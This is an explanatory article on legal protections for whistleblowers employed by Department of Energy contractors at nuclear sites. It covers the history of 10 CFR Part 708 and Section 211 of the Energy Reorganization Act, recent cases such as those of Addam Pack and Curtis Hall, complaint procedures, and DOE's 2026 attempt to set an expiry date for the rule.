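# Whistleblower protections for employees of Department of Energy contractors

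## Why contractor employees at nuclear sites needed their own protection

The United States government owns its nuclear weapons sites, the sites where it is cleaning up waste from weapons production, and most of the national laboratories that do its energy and weapons research. The Department of Energy (DOE) pays private companies and universities to run most of these sites, and those contractors hire the staff. A chemist at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico or a process operator at the Hanford Site in Washington State therefore usually works for a contractor, not the government. The main federal law against punishing whistleblowers covers only federal employees, so it does not protect contractor employees who report a leaking tank or a falsified inspection record.

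Two sets of rules provide most of the missing protection. DOE investigates and decides complaints under its regulation 10 CFR Part 708 (Part 708), and the Department of Labor administers Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. 5851. Both have covered DOE contractors since 1992. An employee who wins under either can get the job back, with back pay and legal costs.

### A customer that is also the regulator

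The legal basis for most of this work is the management and operating contract. The eCFR's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019), the government's online text of Part 708, defines it as an agreement to operate, maintain or support a research, development, production or testing establishment that the government owns or leases and uses wholly or mainly for DOE's programs. At a contractor-operated laboratory, a company or university employs the people who work in the government's buildings.

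The budgets and hazards at DOE nuclear sites are large. In its 2016 report *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked closely at three sites: Hanford, Los Alamos and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Each had a budget of around $2 billion in fiscal year 2013. Together they had about a third of DOE's roughly 150 nuclear facilities with the potential for significant on-site consequences.

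DOE decides what work these sites do and pays for it. It is also their main safety regulator and can enforce its own nuclear safety standards and penalize contractors that break them. GAO described this arrangement as unusual among operators of nuclear facilities. At a commercial power plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets and enforces the nuclear safety rules, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) generally regulates worker safety. Neither agency owns the plant or needs its output. The NRC generally has no authority over DOE facilities, and OSHA regulates worker safety only at DOE sites where DOE does not.

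DOE has a conflict of interest because it regulates safety at its own sites and bears the cost of delay if it stops work there, whereas the utility bears that cost if the NRC stops work at a power plant. *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing*, a January 2026 proposal, shows DOE in both roles. In it, DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy proposed to amend DOE's worker safety regulations to speed the approval and deployment of reactors under DOE's own jurisdiction.

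Under the Price-Anderson Act, DOE also agrees to cover its contractors' liability for a nuclear accident. In *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule on expiry dates for its regulations, DOE called this indemnity critical to getting contractors to do the work.

Some outside scrutiny comes from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to analyze safety at defense nuclear sites and make recommendations to the Secretary of Energy. The board can set reporting requirements for DOE, but it cannot issue regulations or otherwise compel DOE to act. Inside DOE, an enforcement office separate from the site managers can investigate violations and impose civil penalties. That office has no power over contractors of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the semiautonomous part of DOE that maintains the weapons stockpile. The head of that administration makes enforcement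 decisions about its contractors.

### Why DOE needs to hear from contractor employees

The enforcement office can act only on violations it knows about, and one of its sources is a database in which contractors record their own safety violations. DOE encourages these reports but generally does not require them, so a contractor can often keep quiet about a problem until an employee speaks up.

Contractor employees do most of DOE's mission work. GAO found that the Secretary of Energy and other senior officials had repeatedly recognized these employees' disclosures as a main source of information about threats to safety and quality.

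Judges have made the same point about the commercial industry. In *Kansas Gas & Electric v. Brock* (1985), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described a power plant's internal quality program as the "eyes and ears" of the NRC because the program's inspectors are always on site. In 1997, the Eleventh Circuit wrote that plant workers are among the people best placed to prevent a fire in the steel and concrete structure around a reactor, and warned that fear of retaliation would put nuclear safety at risk. Both cases concerned plants with an outside regulator. The argument is probably stronger at a DOE site, where the regulator has its own reasons to want the work finished.

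The Whistleblower Protection Act, the main statute for federal staff, does not cover contractor employees. DOE acknowledged this problem in *Revisions to the DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019), noting that contractor employees far outnumber its own. Most of the people in a position to notice a hazard at a DOE site therefore needed protection under another law.

### How the law developed, 1978 to 2019

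Congress first protected nuclear workers in 1978, when it added an employee protection section, then numbered 210, to the Energy Reorganization Act. Congress wrote the section for the commercial industry, and it applied to companies with an NRC license, applicants for a license, and their contractors and subcontractors. It protected employees who started a proceeding under the nuclear safety laws, testified in one, or assisted in a proceeding or "in any other action to carry out the purposes" of those laws. It did not mention employees who raised concerns only with their employer.

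In 1984 two appeals courts disagreed about whether the law protected employees who raised safety concerns internally. In the first case, Robert Mackowiak inspected the work of University Nuclear Systems, a subcontractor installing heating and ventilation at a commercial nuclear plant in Richland, Washington. When he found a faulty item, he had to put a red tag on it and file a report, and work could not resume until the engineers had resolved the problem. The company laid him off in January 1982. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984), the Ninth Circuit held that the law protected his internal complaints. NRC regulations require companies to give inspectors enough independence to find problems, so the court reasoned that everything an inspector did was in a real sense part of an NRC proceeding. The court also noted that Congress had modeled the whistleblower provision on a mine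 safety law, which another court had already read as covering complaints to the employer.

Six months later the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984). Charles Atchison, a quality control inspector at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, had written three reports on defective welds and unqualified inspectors. One concerned welds near the ones he was supposed to inspect, and a later inspection confirmed some of the defects. His superior wanted him gone because "he refuses to limit his scope of responsibility". The court held that the statute did not protect reports made only within the company. The judges reasoned that "any other action", in a list that begins with formal proceedings, must mean something like a formal proceeding. They also observed that in 1977 Congress had expressly protected miners who complained to their employers, but that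 the 1978 nuclear law had no such wording. The Ninth Circuit had used the same mining law to support the opposite result. Finally, the Fifth Circuit judges worried that under the Labor Department's broader reading, any engineer who lost an argument about a design might claim protection, because almost every decision at a nuclear company has some bearing on safety.

The Fifth Circuit's rule was a fairly persuasive reading of the text but poor safety policy. Inspectors are employed to write internal reports, yet a company could fire an inspector over a report as long as the inspector had not yet gone to the government. This gave inspectors a reason to go to the government before telling their employer, and gave employers a reason to fire them before they could. The Tenth Circuit sided with the Ninth in *Kansas Gas & Electric v. Brock*, and successive Secretaries of Labor took the same view,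 but the narrower rule still applied in the Fifth Circuit.

The dispute did not matter at DOE sites, because the 1978 law did not cover DOE's contractors. Edwin Bricker, a process operator, had reported health and safety hazards at Hanford's Plutonium Finishing Plant. The judge dismissed his suit, *Bricker v. Rockwell Hanford Operations* (1991), finding that Congress had deliberately declined to protect the employees of DOE's private contractors. Going to the government would not have helped Bricker either.

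Two fixes followed within about a year. On March 3, 1992, DOE published the first version of Part 708, which gave contractor employees protections similar to those of federal staff. Congress then amended the 1978 section and renumbered it 211 in a large energy bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed on October 24. *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act* (1992), a commentary by staff of the Labor Department's administrative law judges, sets the old and new wording side by side. The amendment expressly protected an employee who notified the employer of a violation, which appeared to settle the dispute against the Fifth Circuit's position. It also expanded the definition of "employer" to include contractors and subcontractors that DOE indemnifies. Representative Ron Wyden told the House that this second change was a response to the *Bricker* ruling.

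The two remedies overlap, but different departments rule on the complaints. The Department of Labor, which has no stake in DOE projects, decides complaints under Section 211. DOE's own Office of Hearings and Appeals decides those under Part 708, although DOE is also the contractor's customer and regulator.

DOE has rewritten Part 708 twice. The 1999 revision turned the rule into questions and answers that addressed the employee as "you". The second revision, which took effect on October 1, 2019, dropped the "you" and required an investigation before any hearing. Hearings without one had tended to sprawl, which put employees without lawyers at a disadvantage. The revision also allowed a judge to dismiss a complaint before the investigation ended, and provided that neither side could overturn a decision merely because DOE had issued it late. Only one member of the public commented on the proposal,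 complaining that it did not draw attention to the protections available under federal statutes and at the Department of Labor. DOE replied that it would be inappropriate for its hearings office to impose requirements about programs the office did not run.

A regulation is also easier to remove than a statute. In May 2026 DOE issued *Zero-Based Regulating*, which would have made Part 708 expire on July 13, 2027 unless the department chose to extend it. DOE gave several rules on security and classified information five years instead of one, and exempted its main nuclear safety rules. *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026), reports that DOE withdrew the measure in July after adverse comments. But DOE had published a proposed rule with identical provisions the same day it issued the measure, and could still adopt that rule after considering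 the comments. Section 211 does not face this risk because only Congress can repeal it.

### Protected disclosure, retaliation and the burden of proof

Mackowiak's case is a good illustration of the three ideas on which both laws depend, even though the plant was a commercial one.

The law forbids punishing an employee for a protected disclosure, which is a report that qualifies by its subject and recipient. The Ninth Circuit read the law to protect Mackowiak's reports of faulty work. The employee does not have to be right. Under Part 708, for example, the employee must reasonably believe that the information reveals a serious danger or violation.

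Retaliation is adverse treatment at work because of such an act, including dismissal, threats, demotion and worse assignments. In September 1981 Mackowiak and his wife, who was also an inspector at the company, met NRC investigators at their home. The company's quality assurance manager later asked an NRC inspector whether Mackowiak was involved in the allegations, and the inspector said yes. On October 22, the day the NRC discussed the allegations with company officials, managers gave Mackowiak a written warning about a "negative and mistrustful attitude" and moved him to another shift. The company then transferred him to a job he considered inferior, and later laid him off.

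Employers rarely admit to retaliation, and they usually have another reason to offer. University Nuclear Systems had to cut its workforce by about eight percent. The union contract protected senior employees only if their ability and efficiency were substantially equal to those of their juniors, and the company decided that Mackowiak's attitude made him inferior to inspectors with less seniority. It never disputed his technical competence, and his manager wrote him a strong letter of recommendation.

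Section 211 and Part 708 both deal with mixed motives by dividing the burden of proof. The employee must first show that the protected act was more likely than not a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the employer's decision, even if other reasons did too. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not", that it would have done the same thing without the protected act.

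The test was easier on employers in Mackowiak's day. The employee had to show that the protected act was a "motivating" factor, and the employer could still win by showing that it would more likely than not have made the same decision anyway. The Secretary of Labor had found for the company on that basis. The Ninth Circuit said contractors may not fire inspectors "because they do their jobs too well", and it sent the case back because nobody had separated the legally protected parts of Mackowiak's "bad attitude" from the rest. Red-tagging an unattended tool storage area was probably just troublesome behavior, but a memo alleging that colleagues had falsified records looked like part of the job.

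In October 1992, Congress raised the employer's burden of proof in Section 211, but a nuclear employer that meets the higher standard still escapes all liability. Department of Labor staff described this outcome as a middle ground. Congress had gone further the year before for workplace discrimination, where an employer that acts partly from an illegal motive has broken the law even if it would have made the same decision anyway.

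Under Part 708's section on burdens of proof, the contractor has to prove that it would have taken the same action without the employee's disclosure. The rule's definition of retaliation is slightly awkward on this point. It covers only actions that the contractor would not have taken "but for" the disclosure, which on its own might suggest that the employee has to prove the connection. Placing the burden on the contractor could decide the case for an employee who has no access to the managers' emails or to the discussions behind a layoff list.

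## What Part 708 protects and how a complaint is decided

Part 708 protects an employee of a DOE contractor who reports a danger or wrongdoing, takes part in certain official proceedings, or refuses dangerous work. If the employer retaliates, the employee can complain to DOE, whose Office of Hearings and Appeals investigates and decides the case. The regulation does not define some of its most important phrases, including "reasonably believes" and "substantial and specific danger", and much of its meaning therefore comes from the decisions of the office's administrative judges.

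### Who can complain

The eCFR text defines a "contractor" as any seller of goods or services that has a DOE contract, or a subcontract under one, for work directly related to activities at a facility that DOE owns or leases. A roofing firm several tiers below the company that runs a laboratory can therefore be a contractor. Anyone who works for a contractor is an employee. Former employees count if they allege that the contractor ended their employment because of protected conduct. The definition of "employee" does not mention job applicants, so a whistleblower has no obvious claim under Part 708 against the next contractor at a site if it refuses to hire them.

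Kiewit Nuclear Solutions hired Addam Pack in 2024 as a safety manager for construction work on the Spent Fuel Handling Project, at DOE's Idaho National Laboratory site. Kiewit was a subcontractor to Fluor Marine Propulsion, which held the management and operating contract. Pack reported that Kiewit was failing to protect workers' lungs and hearing as the rules required, and the company dismissed him in April 2025. In the Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Addam Pack* (2026), Administrative Judge Kristin Martin found that the dismissal was retaliation. Her decision is a useful guide to the current rule because Kiewit contested most parts of the claim.

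### Reporting, taking part and refusing

A disclosure qualifies for protection if the employee reasonably believes that the information reveals one of these:

- a substantial violation of a law or regulation
- a substantial and specific danger, whether to workers or to the health or safety of the public
- fraud, abuse of authority, or gross mismanagement or waste of money

Any one of them is enough, so an employee who reports a serious danger does not also have to show that somebody broke a rule. This matters when no regulation covers the hazard.

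Part 708 also protects employees who take part in a congressional proceeding or in a Part 708 case. For example, a colleague who testifies for Pack could file a separate complaint if Kiewit punished them for testifying. The text has no reasonable-belief requirement for witnesses.

Refusing to work is riskier for the employee. Part 708 protects a refusal only if the employee believes the work would violate a federal health or safety law, or reasonably fears that it would seriously injure someone. A fear is reasonable if a reasonable person in the same circumstances would see a substantial risk of a serious accident, injury or impairment of health, or if the employee lacks the training or skills to do the work safely.

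Before refusing, the employee must also ask the employer to correct the violation or remove the danger, and the employer must decline. Within 30 days after refusing, the employee must report the problem to one of the recipients listed in the rule and give the reasons for the refusal. An employee who walks off a job first and explains later has no claim based on the refusal, but might still have one based on the explanation, because a report to the employer can be a protected disclosure.

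### Who has to receive the report

Part 708 protects a disclosure only if it is made to the employer, a higher-tier contractor, a DOE official, a member of Congress, or another government official responsible for overseeing operations at a DOE site. "DOE official" covers only people at DOE whose duties include managing programs, or investigating or enforcing the laws that apply to contractors or to the subject of the contract. The rule does not limit other government officials to federal ones, so a state inspector with oversight duties at a site would probably qualify.

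The list does not include journalists, advocacy groups or the general public. Part 708 therefore does not protect an engineer's disclosure of a leak directly to a newspaper, even if the story is accurate and the danger is grave. A report made only to the employer can be protected, however, which avoids the problem that defeated Charles Atchison, the Comanche Peak inspector whose internal reports the Fifth Circuit held to be unprotected.

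Pack's last reports went to Syntrio, an outside company that ran Kiewit's safety hotline. Martin treated them as disclosures to Kiewit, since Kiewit had hired Syntrio to collect safety concerns and pass them on. She accepted five of the seven disclosures Pack alleged. The other two were a telephone call he said he made to the Office of Hearings and Appeals in February 2025 and a later conversation in which he said he told a Kiewit lawyer that he was the "DOE whistleblower". Martin rejected both because the case record contained no evidence of the call and only Pack's own testimony supported the conversation. Part 708 does not require a disclosure to be in writing, but an employee would be wise to make it by email in case it has to be proved later.

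Some complaints fall outside the rule altogether:

- Complaints of discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or age belong elsewhere.
- An employee cannot complain about misconduct that he or she deliberately caused or knowingly joined, unless the employer directed it. An inspector whose boss orders a false entry in a log can therefore still complain.
- Ordinary disputes over terms and conditions of employment, in the sense of federal labor law, do not qualify unless they stem from protected conduct.
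- An employee who has chosen another legal remedy for the same facts generally cannot use Part 708 as well.
- Improperly disclosing classified or other sensitive information in the course of the report also disqualifies the complaint.

### What makes a belief reasonable

Martin took her test for a reasonable belief from the office's 2013 decision on a complaint by Denise Hunter. The test is whether a reasonable person in the employee's position, with the same level of experience, could believe that the disclosure met one of the criteria. Under earlier decisions, the employee need not name the law involved, and the office once accepted a complainant who knew of a requirement from posters at work. Those decisions also established that a question can be a disclosure and that an employee who reports a problem partly to protect his own reputation is still protected.

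One of Pack's two main allegations concerned respirators, which construction workers need around silica dust, a cause of incurable lung disease. Federal rules require the employer to keep records showing that each wearer is medically fit to use a respirator and that the mask fits. Pack searched Kiewit's files, asked the training staff, and contacted two outside medical providers, but found no such records. In December 2024 he recommended that Kiewit suspend all respirator use at the project until it complied.

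The other concerned noise. OSHA's construction rules require a hearing conservation program when noise averages 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, but DOE's worker safety rule, 10 CFR Part 851, sets a stricter limit of 85. Pack argued that the company had to measure the noise without subtracting what ear protection blocks, and that exposed workers needed annual hearing tests. Kiewit's industrial hygienist, Jerome Clark, wrote a paper taking the opposite view. After Pack sent managers a DOE policy document that contradicted the paper, the district safety manager, Rusty Brown, told him that the site did not follow Part 851 and added: "No more debate. Start following direction." At the hearing, Brown testified that Part 851 did apply.

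Martin thought reasonable people might disagree about ear protection, although the evidence favored Pack's reading. She did not need to settle the matter, because Pack needed only a reasonable belief. His belief was reasonable because he had relevant training and years of experience at DOE sites, the plain wording supported him, and Kiewit's own president confirmed that Part 851 governed the work.

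The violation must also be substantial. Kiewit pointed out that Pack had reported only potential violations, and Pack admitted at the hearing that he could not say whether any worker had been overexposed. Martin replied that failing to comply with a whole component of a safety regime, such as recordkeeping, could be substantial. The office has previously counted lesser violations as substantial. It held in Hunter's case that omitting one employee's background check was enough, and in 2001 it said the same about contractor employees who used the company's internet connection to send sexually explicit material.

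A second recent case had the opposite outcome. Curtis Hall was an instrument technician for Central Plateau Cleanup Company, which runs a Hanford building where highly radioactive capsules of cesium and strontium are stored under water. On August 30, 2022, he watched colleagues replace a flow switch at one of the pools. The new switch differed from the old one, and a colleague shortened its metal paddle with a hacksaw. Hall believed that the switch helped maintain the water level and that its failure could expose the capsules and cause a nuclear accident.

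Another administrative judge, James Thompson (2025), held in *In the Matter of Curtis Hall II* that this belief was not reasonable, and denied Hall relief. Hall had misunderstood what the switch did. The engineering documents called for the cut, the replacement had the required quality rating, and it passed a test after installation. Hall had attended a briefing before the job where his supervisor mentioned the document authorizing a different part, but Hall never asked to see the work package. Thompson wrote that Hall could not meet his burden by pointing to a lack of information he had not tried to obtain.

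The two rulings are consistent, but they show that experience can help or hurt an employee. Pack's expertise made his reading of the rules more credible. Hall had worked in nuclear facilities for fourteen years, and Thompson held him to what someone with that background should have known or asked. Pack had also spent weeks looking for the missing records before he said they did not exist.

DOE created the program to encourage employees to come forward, and Thompson's approach could deter some of them. A technician who sees someone take a hacksaw to a part at a nuclear facility should probably say something immediately. If the law protects only employees who check the paperwork first, some will wait and others will not report at all. Under the opposite rule, though, any employee facing dismissal could claim protection for raising a concern that a colleague could have resolved in a minute.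 Thompson's decision still allows protection for a mistaken employee who makes a reasonable effort to find out the facts.

### Substantial and specific danger

Hall's other main concern was water he saw on his first day at the building, running from an evaporative cooler across the asphalt outside, with slick algae in it. He estimated that it covered an area about 12 feet by 30 feet. He raised it as a safety concern at a meeting the next morning. Hall said he warned that somebody could be seriously injured or die, but two managers remembered a milder statement.

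Thompson considered how likely harm was, when it might occur, and what kind of harm it would be. Somebody could slip at any time, and a fall on asphalt can injure or kill. But the runoff was easy to see and avoid, orange cones marked it, and management had workers sweep it. Thompson concluded that the likelihood of harm was very low and that, even though a fall could be fatal, Hall could not reasonably have believed the danger to be substantial and specific.

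Federal courts use the same considerations for federal employees. The leading case is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). The chief of the US Park Police brought it after she lost her job for speaking publicly about staffing and safety. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that heard most such cases, explained that the likelihood and timing of a harm help determine whether the danger is specific, while the harm's possible consequences help determine whether the danger is substantial. Harm that could occur only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify.

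Thompson's conclusion about the algae seems sensible, but some of his evidence is harder to reconcile with a test of what the employee could reasonably believe. He relied partly on a safety professional's testimony that nobody had reported slipping, which Hall could not have known when he spoke up on his third day in the job. The lack of reports is also weak evidence of safety if people do not report near misses. Hall testified that he later slipped there without falling and did not report it because he was unhurt.

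The test is likely to be hardest on employees who warn of rare disasters, because such a disaster is unlikely on any given day and they may not be able to say when it would happen. They are usually better off if they can also cite a rule. Pack did not have to estimate anyone's chance of lung disease, because he could show that the regulations required records and that Kiewit did not seem to have them.

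### How far federal whistleblower law applies

When the Department of Energy (DOE) revised Part 708 in 2019, it described the rule's protections as similar to those of the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Parties therefore often cite cases under that law. Kiewit cited them to argue that Pack's disclosures were not protected because finding safety problems was his job. Federal courts had once held that the Act did not protect reports made in the normal course of an employee's duties. Congress overturned that holding for federal employees in 2012, but DOE did not copy the new wording into Part 708, so Kiewit argued that the old cases still governed DOE contractors.

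Martin rejected this. Part 708 is not part of the federal employees' statute and does not take its authority from it, so court decisions about the statute are guidance at most. A federal district court in Ohio reached a similar conclusion in 2017, when a contractor made the same argument about an employee's duty to report theft. The hearings office has applied the principle against employees too. In 2014 it refused to apply the looser standards that Congress had adopted two years earlier to Edward Gallrein's complaint, because the text of Part 708 comes first.

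Kiewit's argument, if it had succeeded, would have made the rule largely ineffective, because companies could have dismissed safety managers, inspectors and industrial hygienists, the people most likely to find violations, for reporting them. The Ninth Circuit had identified the same problem, in a slightly different legal form, in Robert Mackowiak's case four decades earlier.

### From complaint to decision

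An employee has 90 days to file from the day they knew, or should have known, of the retaliation. This period is paused for up to 150 days while an internal grievance is under way. If an employer's grievance and arbitration procedure applies, the employee must normally use it first, but can go to DOE if 150 days pass without a final decision. DOE has discretion to accept a late complaint if the employee gives a good reason for the delay.

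A complaint goes to the head of the DOE field office that oversees the contract or, if headquarters oversees it, to the director of employee concerns there. It needs no special form, but the employee must sign it and describe both the protected conduct and the retaliation. DOE sends a copy to the employer, so the complainant cannot remain anonymous. Pack filed his complaint 53 days after his dismissal.

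The employer can respond, and the employee then has 10 days to comment on the response. The head of the field office can then dismiss the complaint, for instance because it is late, is frivolous, or does not describe anything that Part 708 covers. The employer can also end the case by formally offering the remedy the employee requested, or an equivalent. This arrangement is uncomfortable because the official who decides whether to dismiss the complaint also manages the site and depends on the contractor's work. The employee can appeal a dismissal to the director of the Office of Hearings and Appeals within 10 days, and the director should rule within 30 days.

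If a complaint proceeds, it goes to the Office of Hearings and Appeals, whose director appoints an investigator. The investigator can enter the workplace, copy records, take sworn statements and require documents, and the contractor must make its employees available. Witnesses other than the complainant can ask the investigator to keep their names confidential. If the case appears to have no chance of success, the investigator can ask for a judge to consider dismissing it early. Otherwise the investigator writes a report and takes no further part in the case.

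An administrative judge then holds a hearing, unless both sides agree to do without one. Witnesses testify under oath and face cross-examination. The judge can order each side to hand over evidence and can issue subpoenas. Formal rules of evidence do not apply. The judge may rely on the investigator's report but does not have to accept it.

Either side can appeal the judge's initial decision to the office's director, who reviews legal questions afresh but overturns findings of fact only for clear error. Skipping this step is risky for an employee who plans to go to court, because under the rule administrative remedies are not exhausted until the director has decided an appeal.

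If everyone takes the full time and nobody gets an extension, the eCFR deadlines add up as follows.

| Step | Time allowed | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| DOE sends the complaint to the employer | 15 days | 15 |
| Employer responds | 15 days | 30 |
| DOE refers the case to the Office of Hearings and Appeals | 25 days | 55 |
| Investigator issues a report | 60 days | 115 |
| Judge holds the hearing | 90 days | 205 |
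| Judge issues the initial decision | 60 days | 265 |
| A party files a notice of appeal | 15 days | 280 |
| That party files a statement of the issues | 15 days | 295 |
| The other side responds | 20 days | 315 |
| Director decides the appeal | 60 days | 375 |

The appeal decision should therefore come about 375 days after the complaint. The minimum for a fully contested case is somewhat longer, because the judge's 60 days begin only when the transcript or any written closing arguments arrive. After the appeal, a party has 30 days to ask the Secretary of Energy for a review. The Secretary will change the result only in extraordinary circumstances and has no deadline for deciding.

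The Secretary can extend any deadline in the rule, and the director of the Office of Hearings and Appeals can extend most deadlines from the investigation to the appeal decision. Pack waited 346 days for his initial decision, compared with 265 in the table. His hearing took place in February 2026, at least 104 days after the investigator's report, and Martin ruled 57 days after the closing briefs. She also asked for further briefs on back pay and on whether Pack should return to his job, and the time for an appeal would start only after her order on those matters.

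Hall waited 715 days for a decision, and he lost. He filed his complaint with DOE's employee concerns program at Hanford on June 8, 2023. It took 161 days to reach the hearings office, compared with the 55-day limit shown in the table. The investigation ended almost six months later. The parties then argued over motions to dismiss and to revise the complaint. The hearing, in November 2024, lasted six days and included fourteen witnesses and more than 150 exhibits. Someone without a job or a lawyer would struggle to pursue a case like this for two years.

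### Proving the connection

Under section 708.29, Pack had to show that his disclosures were a contributing factor in the alleged retaliation. Kiewit then had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without them.

An employer's action counts as retaliation only if it affects the employee's job. Pack also complained about Brown's email and about Kiewit's refusal to show him the results of later noise tests. The judge accepted neither as retaliation because neither had changed his pay or terms of employment, and Kiewit had given him a raise after the email. That left the dismissal as the only action that could count. Pack also produced an anonymous text message suggesting that a manager had blamed the dismissal on his performance, but he could not establish who sent it.

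Employees can usually prove a contributing factor by showing that the employer knew of the disclosure and acted soon afterward. The hearings office has accepted gaps of up to nine months between a disclosure and the employer's action, but has found a year too long. Kiewit dismissed Pack five months after his first disclosure and less than two weeks after his last. The evidence did not show that Kiewit's president, Michael Rinehart, who made the decision, knew who had called the hotline, but he had relied on managers who knew about Pack's disclosures. Martin attributed their knowledge to him, which prevents a company from protecting itself by having an uninformed executive make the decision.

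Judges weigh the strength of the contractor's evidence for its stated reason, any motive to retaliate, and how the contractor treated similar employees who had not made disclosures. Kiewit said the project it had hired Pack for had been delayed by a year and that he had turned down other posts. It had no documents recording any such offers, and Pack did not remember them. Pack had also been working on another project, which was still under way at the time of the hearing. Brown testified that the company had since split Pack's work into two positions.

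As for motive, Clark had emailed Brown in November 2024 about Pack's position on hearing tests, warning that the "annual cost implications are very significant" for all of Kiewit's construction work. Kiewit said it had moved the other employees from the delayed project to new ones but offered no records, so Martin counted that factor for neither side. She found that Kiewit had not met its burden of proof.

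Kiewit also relied on the "but for" wording in section 708.2, which defines retaliation. It argued that Pack had to prove that Kiewit would not have dismissed him but for his disclosures, not just that the disclosures were a contributing factor in his dismissal. In a footnote to its decision, the Department of Energy responded that section 708.29 states the employee's burden clearly and that the office has applied it for decades. It added that the "but for" question is still addressed, because an employee cannot win if the contractor proves that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

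This is probably the better reading. Section 708.29 requires the employee to show a contributing factor in an "alleged" act of retaliation, so it does not assume that the employee has already proved everything in the definition. Kiewit's reading would make the contractor's burden almost redundant, since an employee who had proved that the dismissal would not have happened without the disclosure would already have refuted the contractor's defense. Still, the wording allows contractors to repeat the argument on appeal or in court, and DOE could prevent this by deleting two words from the definition or rewriting the clause.

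The choice of test matters most when records are missing. Kiewit had no paperwork on the decision to dismiss Pack, no written job offers, and no evidence of what happened to his colleagues. Those gaps counted against Kiewit because it had the burden of proof, whereas they would have counted against Pack under the test Kiewit proposed.

### A rule that DOE can change or withdraw

DOE can amend or repeal Part 708 without a vote in Congress, and it has tried to change the rule twice since the start of 2025.

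The first change, in May 2025, was minor. The Department of Energy's *Revisions to the Office of Hearings and Appeals Procedural Regulations* (2025) removed section 708.10, which encouraged employees and contractors to settle complaints through mediation and similar methods. DOE said the section gave nobody any rights. It used a direct final rule, a shortcut for uncontroversial changes. Such a rule takes effect on a set date unless the agency receives significant objections.

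Three people commented, two of them anonymously. One or both of the anonymous commenters argued that employees would be less likely to hear about a cheaper way to resolve disputes and that a federal statute required the section. Bridget Dooling, a professor, objected that DOE had not justified using the shortcut. In July DOE replied that it would continue to tell the parties about mediation, as other sections of Part 708 require, and that it had given the public a fair chance to comment. Employees lost very little when the removal took effect on August 13, 2025, less than three months after DOE announced it.

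The second attempt could have ended the whole program. An April 2025 executive order on energy production directed DOE and other agencies to put expiry dates on regulations issued under certain energy laws, including the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. DOE had relied partly on that act when it wrote Part 708, so the order covered its whistleblower rule. DOE responded in May 2026 with another direct final rule, which set Part 708 to expire in one year.

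The Department of Energy (2026) said that expiry dates would force it to review old rules, while a promise to review them would not. The Secretary or a delegate could extend a regulation for up to five years at a time, but only after finding in writing that the extension was warranted. DOE promised to ask for public comment before letting any regulation lapse. It also said its general policy was to withdraw any regulation that was neither required by statute nor critical to the public interest.

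DOE's worker safety rule, Part 851, was not on the list of regulations with expiry dates, so Kiewit would still have had to test its workers' respirators if Part 708 had lapsed. But DOE would no longer have had its own procedure for an employee who lost his job after reporting that Kiewit had not tested them.

The attorneys general of fourteen states objected to DOE's rule on the last day for comments. Their *Comments on Direct Final Rule Entitled "Zero-Based Regulating"* (2026) argued that the rule amounted to a delayed repeal of more than 500 regulations in 28 parts of the federal code. They complained that DOE had not explained what each part did or what would happen without it, and had given more reasons for the regulations it exempted than for those it listed. They also noted that the White House office that reviews regulations had classified the rule as significant, although DOE called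 it uncontroversial.

The main weakness they identified was that Part 708 could expire under this procedure because officials were busy or forgot, whereas an agency normally has to act and defend its reasons to repeal a regulation. DOE's promise to invite comments would reduce that risk, but another commenter, whose argument Foley & Lardner summarized, pointed out that a regulation would expire on schedule even if DOE broke the promise.

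DOE withdrew the direct final rule on July 9, 2026, four days before it was due to take effect. As of August 6, the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the same definitions and protections, with no expiry date in force. But the matching proposal (Department of Energy, 2026) was still pending after the withdrawal, and DOE had announced no timetable for a final version, according to Foley & Lardner.

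The proposal lists Part 708 among the regulations that would expire 365 days after a final rule takes effect. A fully contested complaint takes 375 days when everyone meets the deadlines, so an employee who filed on the day the final rule took effect could still be waiting for an appeal decision when Part 708 expired, unless DOE extended it first.

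## Section 211 and the Department of Labor route

Section 211 lets employees of many DOE contractors file a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor. Employees who have waited a year without a final decision can start again in federal court. The statute covers fewer subjects than Part 708, protecting reports about the nuclear safety laws but not reports of fraud or waste in general.

### Who the law covers

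The current *Employee protection* section of the U.S. Code still covers the commercial nuclear industry, including companies licensed by a state instead of the NRC. It covers DOE contractors and subcontractors only if DOE indemnifies them under section 170d of the Atomic Energy Act.

Department of Labor staff explained in their 1992 commentary that DOE can indemnify contractors whose activities pose a risk to the public and who have no other financial protection under that act. A company that runs a plutonium building for DOE should easily meet this condition. A company whose DOE work involves no nuclear material is less certain to meet it, and an employee there would have to check the contract. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) Whistleblower Protection Provision*, last revised in December 2021, lists the operator of a DOE national laboratory as a covered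 employer because it is a DOE contractor. That example omits the indemnity condition, which the guide includes elsewhere.

Congress excluded contractors covered by Executive Order 12344, which governs the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, from Section 211. In 2020 the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board applied the exclusion to a subcontractor that was dismantling naval reactor facilities. The exclusion might also have barred a claim by Addam Pack, the Idaho safety manager who won under Part 708, because his employer was working for Fluor Marine Propulsion.

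In 2005 Congress added DOE and the NRC themselves to the employers covered by Section 211, but this has done little for their staff. Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, and courts and the review board have held that Section 211 does not give that consent. OSHA therefore has to dismiss complaints against either agency.

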